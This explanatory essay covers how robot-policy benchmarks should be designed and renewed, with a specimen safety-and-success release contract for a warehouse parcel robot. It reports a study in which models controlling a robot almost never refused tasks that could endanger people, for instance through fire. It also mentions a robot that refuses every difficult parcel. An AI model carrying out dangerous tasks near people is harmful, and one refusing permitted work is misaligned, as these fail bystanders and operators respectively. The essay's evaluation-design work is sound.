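Robot testers have to stage each trial, unlike weather forecasters, who get new outcomes every week. A developer who knows the room, the arm and the objects can tune a policy to them, so testers have reason to hide all three. In RoboArena, evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes. Gao and colleagues also cite the Real Robot Challenge, a competition on robots that teams access through the cloud, and AutoEval, which automatically evaluates policies on real robots.

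Benchmarks also need to report results from each site separately. In another hypothetical example from Yang and colleagues, three sites have success rates of 88%, 86% and 72%. The average of 82% hides the problem at the third site, which a developer who tested only at the first would miss. The altered versions of LIBERO indirectly support hiding test conditions, since moving objects and cameras exposed failures that the original tasks had missed. But there seems to be no evidence yet that tests on hidden hardware continue to distinguish between models for longer.

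Safety needs its own limit because a good average can hide a few severe failures. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls capability and safety "not substitutable". *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, applies this by sorting trials into four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. An ordinary success rate would count safe and unsafe successes together.

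More capable models aren't necessarily more cautious. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested language models that controlled a two-armed robot. GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol by 33 percentage points on the capability tasks. But on several tasks that could endanger people in the room, for instance through fire, no model refused more than 5% of the time. Experiments like this can show whether safety rises with capability, but they can't settle the ethical question of whether a warehouse should ever accept more danger in return for handling more parcels.

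A benchmark with only a safety limit would reward a robot that refuses every difficult parcel. The Quest's rule requiring weekly submissions is one remedy. A warehouse can't force its robot to attempt every pick, but it can penalize refusals. The penalty has to be large enough to give the robot a reason to act, but smaller than the penalty for dropping a parcel, so that the robot still has a reason to refuse.

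Of the eight requirements, rechecking proxies has the most evidence, and *ROSWORLD* (2026) adds a recent case. Five models each attempted 40 computer tasks, first directly and then through a robot that had to make the inputs physically. They succeeded in 185 of 200 direct attempts, but in only 49 with a single-arm probe and 47 with two hands. With two hands, GPT-6 Astra completed 28 of the tasks it had completed directly, while GLM-5.3-Flash completed none. The direct scores averaged over 90%, which left little room for a gap this large between models.

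### Changing the tasks without losing the record

When testers replace tasks, a lower score can mean a worse model or a harder test. To tell which, exam boards use linking items, which are tasks that appear in both the old and new editions.

Suppose an old robot test has 200 tasks, and policy A succeeds on 80% of them. A new edition keeps 50 of these tasks, on which A also succeeded 80% of the time, and replaces the other 150. On the new edition, policy B succeeds on 90% of the 50 old tasks and 70% of the new ones, for a total of 75%. B did better than A on the tasks that both policies tried, but comparing their totals would make B look worse.

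Testers can also use the linking tasks to measure how much harder the new tasks are. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures), B's 90% on the old tasks is 2.20 and its 70% on the new ones is 0.85, so the new tasks are harder by 1.35. If policy C later takes only the new tasks and succeeds on 80%, its log-odds are 1.39 on those tasks and should be about 2.74 on the old ones, which is a 94% success rate. The testers then no longer need the linking tasks, and can use some of the new tasks to link to the next edition.

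This conversion assumes that the gap in difficulty is the same for every policy. It would mislead if the new tasks involved plastic bags and C were unusually good with bags. A leak of the linking tasks would do more damage. If B's developer had trained on them, B's 90% would be too high, the new tasks would look harder than they are, and the conversion would inflate every later score. Testers therefore have to keep the linking tasks secret. They also have to run each task more than once, because a single attempt at each of 50 tasks leaves a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a score of 90%.

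Unlike exam boards, robot testers can store policy A and run it again years later. The stored policy hasn't learned anything, so a change in its score must come from the tasks or the equipment. Physics-based forecasts play a similar role in the Quest, although weather centres update them.

ECMWF is also adding new quantities gradually. From August to November 2026, teams can submit trial forecasts of tropical storm activity and of a tropical rainfall pattern, but these don't count towards any ranking. The three original quantities remain in the test, which ECMWF says will let it monitor progress in methods.

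Language-model researchers often skip this step. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 158 benchmarks and pooled different editions of changing tests. It assumed the editions were equally difficult, which linking items would have let the researchers check.

Their index gives measurable grounds for retiring a test. It combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room remains at the top, and how many capable models report a score on it. Benchmarks that saturate become basic sanity checks. But the index would need changes before it could be used for a robot test. One component is the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. HumanEval, an old programming test, gets a perfect result on this component from only four models, partly because the threshold shrinks with the range. Popularity also makes up nearly a third of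 the index, so wide use raises a test's score whether or not its results are sound. A robot test could use a simpler trigger for retirement, such as two releases in a row whose differences are smaller than the sampling error.

### A contract for the parcel robot

Yang and colleagues describe a hypothetical choice between two warehouse models, each tested in 1,000 trials. Model A succeeds in 94% of trials and takes 12 unsafe actions. Model B succeeds in 91% and takes two. Suppose B is a small model and A is its larger successor. Neither difference is likely due to chance.

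A single score would have to set how many successes offset one unsafe action. Model A gains 30 successes but adds ten unsafe actions, so it scores higher whenever an unsafe action counts for less than three successful picks. The release rule that Yang and colleagues propose avoids this trade-off by requiring a model to meet separate limits on success, unsafe actions and reaction time in every safety-critical situation. The specimen below adapts this rule for the parcel robot, with invented limits.

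| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Install a candidate on one fenced line, or keep the present policy |
| Operating domain | Soft packages up to 5 kg in a wire-mesh container, by day and night; no rigid boxes, and nobody inside the fence |
| Candidate | One fixed version of the model, software, arm and cameras |
| Trials | 1,000 picks in 20 sessions of 50, half of them at a site unknown to the developer, with parcels packed after training ended |
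| Comparison | The present policy makes 1,000 picks from the same starting arrangements |
| Success limit | At least 900 undamaged parcels on the belt within 15 seconds, without help |
| Safety limit | At most four picks in which the arm leaves its marked area or exceeds its speed or force limit; a pick that a supervisor stops counts as unsafe |
| Cost | 1 point for each parcel left to a worker, 5 for each one dropped or damaged |
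| Proxy check | The developer states the simulator's predicted successes beforehand; the simulator stays in use only if the real count falls within the 95% range |
| Decision rule | Among candidates within both limits, install the cheapest if it beats the present policy by more than the 95% margin of error; otherwise keep the present policy |
| Attempts | One per release, and no more than two a year |
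| Expiry | After six months, or after any change to the candidate |
| Revision | If two releases in a row differ by less than the margin of error, replace half the arrangements and keep the rest as linking tasks |

The limits follow from the number of trials. Four unsafe picks in 1,000 give a 95% upper bound of about 0.9% on the true unsafe-pick rate, and a fifth would push the bound above 1%. Likewise, 900 successes in 1,000 give a 95% lower bound above 88% on the true success rate. Sharing starting arrangements removes one source of chance from the comparison between models. *Rho* (2026) used a similar design, testing each model from the same 30 starting states per task.

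The contract also needs a rule for picks that a supervisor stops. In an example from Yang and colleagues, 500 trials include 12 interventions and no known harm, so the share that would have ended badly without the supervisor could be anywhere from zero to 2.4%. Counting every intervention as unsafe is harsh on the developer, but leaving interventions out would reward a robot whose supervisor is quick to stop it.

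The results for the two models could look like this. The success and safety counts come from the hypothetical comparison, and the other numbers are invented.

| | Small model (B) | Large model (A) | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 910 | 940 | At least 900 |
| Unsafe picks | 2 | 12 | At most 4 |
| Left to a worker | 70 | 35 | – |
| Dropped or damaged | 20 | 25 | – |
| Cost in points | 170 | 160 | About 80 below the present policy's 300 |
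| Simulator's prediction (95% range) | 920 (903–937) | 970 (959–981) | Real count within the range |
| Decision | Install | Refuse | |

The large model has more successes and a slightly lower cost, though the ten-point difference is well within the margin of error. It fails only on safety, and extra successes can't make up for that. The simulator predicted the small model's result well but overestimated the large model's, so the warehouse has to stop using it for the new generation until somebody recalibrates it.

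The small model still isn't safe to work beside people. Two unsafe picks in 1,000 is about three an hour at the pace Robotera claims, which is why the contract covers only a fenced line. Removing the fence would take a separate contract requiring a very long run without an unsafe pick. The small model would almost certainly fail within a few hours.

After installation, the warehouse should track how far the robot stays from each limit, not only whether it passes. In one example from Yang and colleagues, a robot has four unsafe actions in 1,500 trials at release and ten in 2,000 later. Both results meet a limit of 1%, but the gap between the limit and the upper bound on the rate of unsafe actions shrinks from 0.39 to 0.15 percentage points. This could be chance, but the operator can use it to decide what to check next.

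### The case for fixed benchmarks

Fixed benchmarks have advantages over a contract like this one. A developer can run a simulated test such as LIBERO overnight for the price of the computing time, and a rival can repeat it. With a hidden test, developers have to trust the people who run it.

A fixed test can also isolate the effect of scale. In *PhysicsBench*, Lee, Jeong and Kang (2026) ranked 66 models for engineering design and simulation on nine datasets, and anyone can regenerate the rankings from the stored results. They trained the models on several amounts of data but kept the test cases the same. The best model changed with the amount of data in six of the seven tasks. If the test cases had also changed, nobody could have told whether the training data or the test cases were responsible.

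A saturated benchmark is still useful for regression testing after testers stop using it to choose between leading models. A fall from 98% to 90% is a clear sign that an update has broken something, even though a rise from 98% to 99% means little. Rerunning a fixed set of closed-loop scenes with stopped school buses before every release might have caught the fault in Waymo's August 2025 software. Fixed tests also allow comparisons over many years without the assumptions behind linking.

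The most obvious objection to renewed tests is that they take too much time and too many resources. With *Inspect Robots*, researchers set up each benchmark in under two days and then needed three to eight hours for each additional model, but they ran only 20 trials per task. Under the parcel contract, comparing two candidates with the present policy takes 3,000 picks, or 100 hours at two minutes per pick, including the reset. The Quest is easier to run because it needs no staged trials, but some participants named limited computing power as a difficulty, and a full result takes more than four months.

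Publishing the rules encourages developers to exploit them, for example by entering many variants of a model. A model whose true rate of unsafe picks is exactly 1% has about a 3% chance of passing the parcel contract's safety limit. If a developer entered ten variants of it, the chance that at least one passed would be roughly one in four, so the contract limits the number of attempts. The Quest has a milder version of this problem, because each team may enter three models and ECMWF ranks the team by its best one. Secret test cases would not help with either problem, since the advantage comes from repeated tries.

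Companies with large fleets would also have an advantage. They encounter unusual parcels and road closures before their rivals do, and can afford more field evidence. A good test should reflect any improvement this experience makes to their models, but the advantage is unfair if only those companies can produce the evidence a contract requires. Independent test sites would help smaller developers, though somebody has to pay for them. The Quest has drawn many students because entry is free and the weather provides the test cases. Even so, most of the industry authors listed on the MicroDuet paper work for Microsoft.

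Renewing a test also makes scores somewhat less comparable across editions, even with linking items. Each conversion between editions adds error, and after five or six editions the total error may be larger than the progress people want to measure. Running a stored policy from the first edition on the latest one avoids these conversions, but only while the old robot arm, or a close copy, still works.
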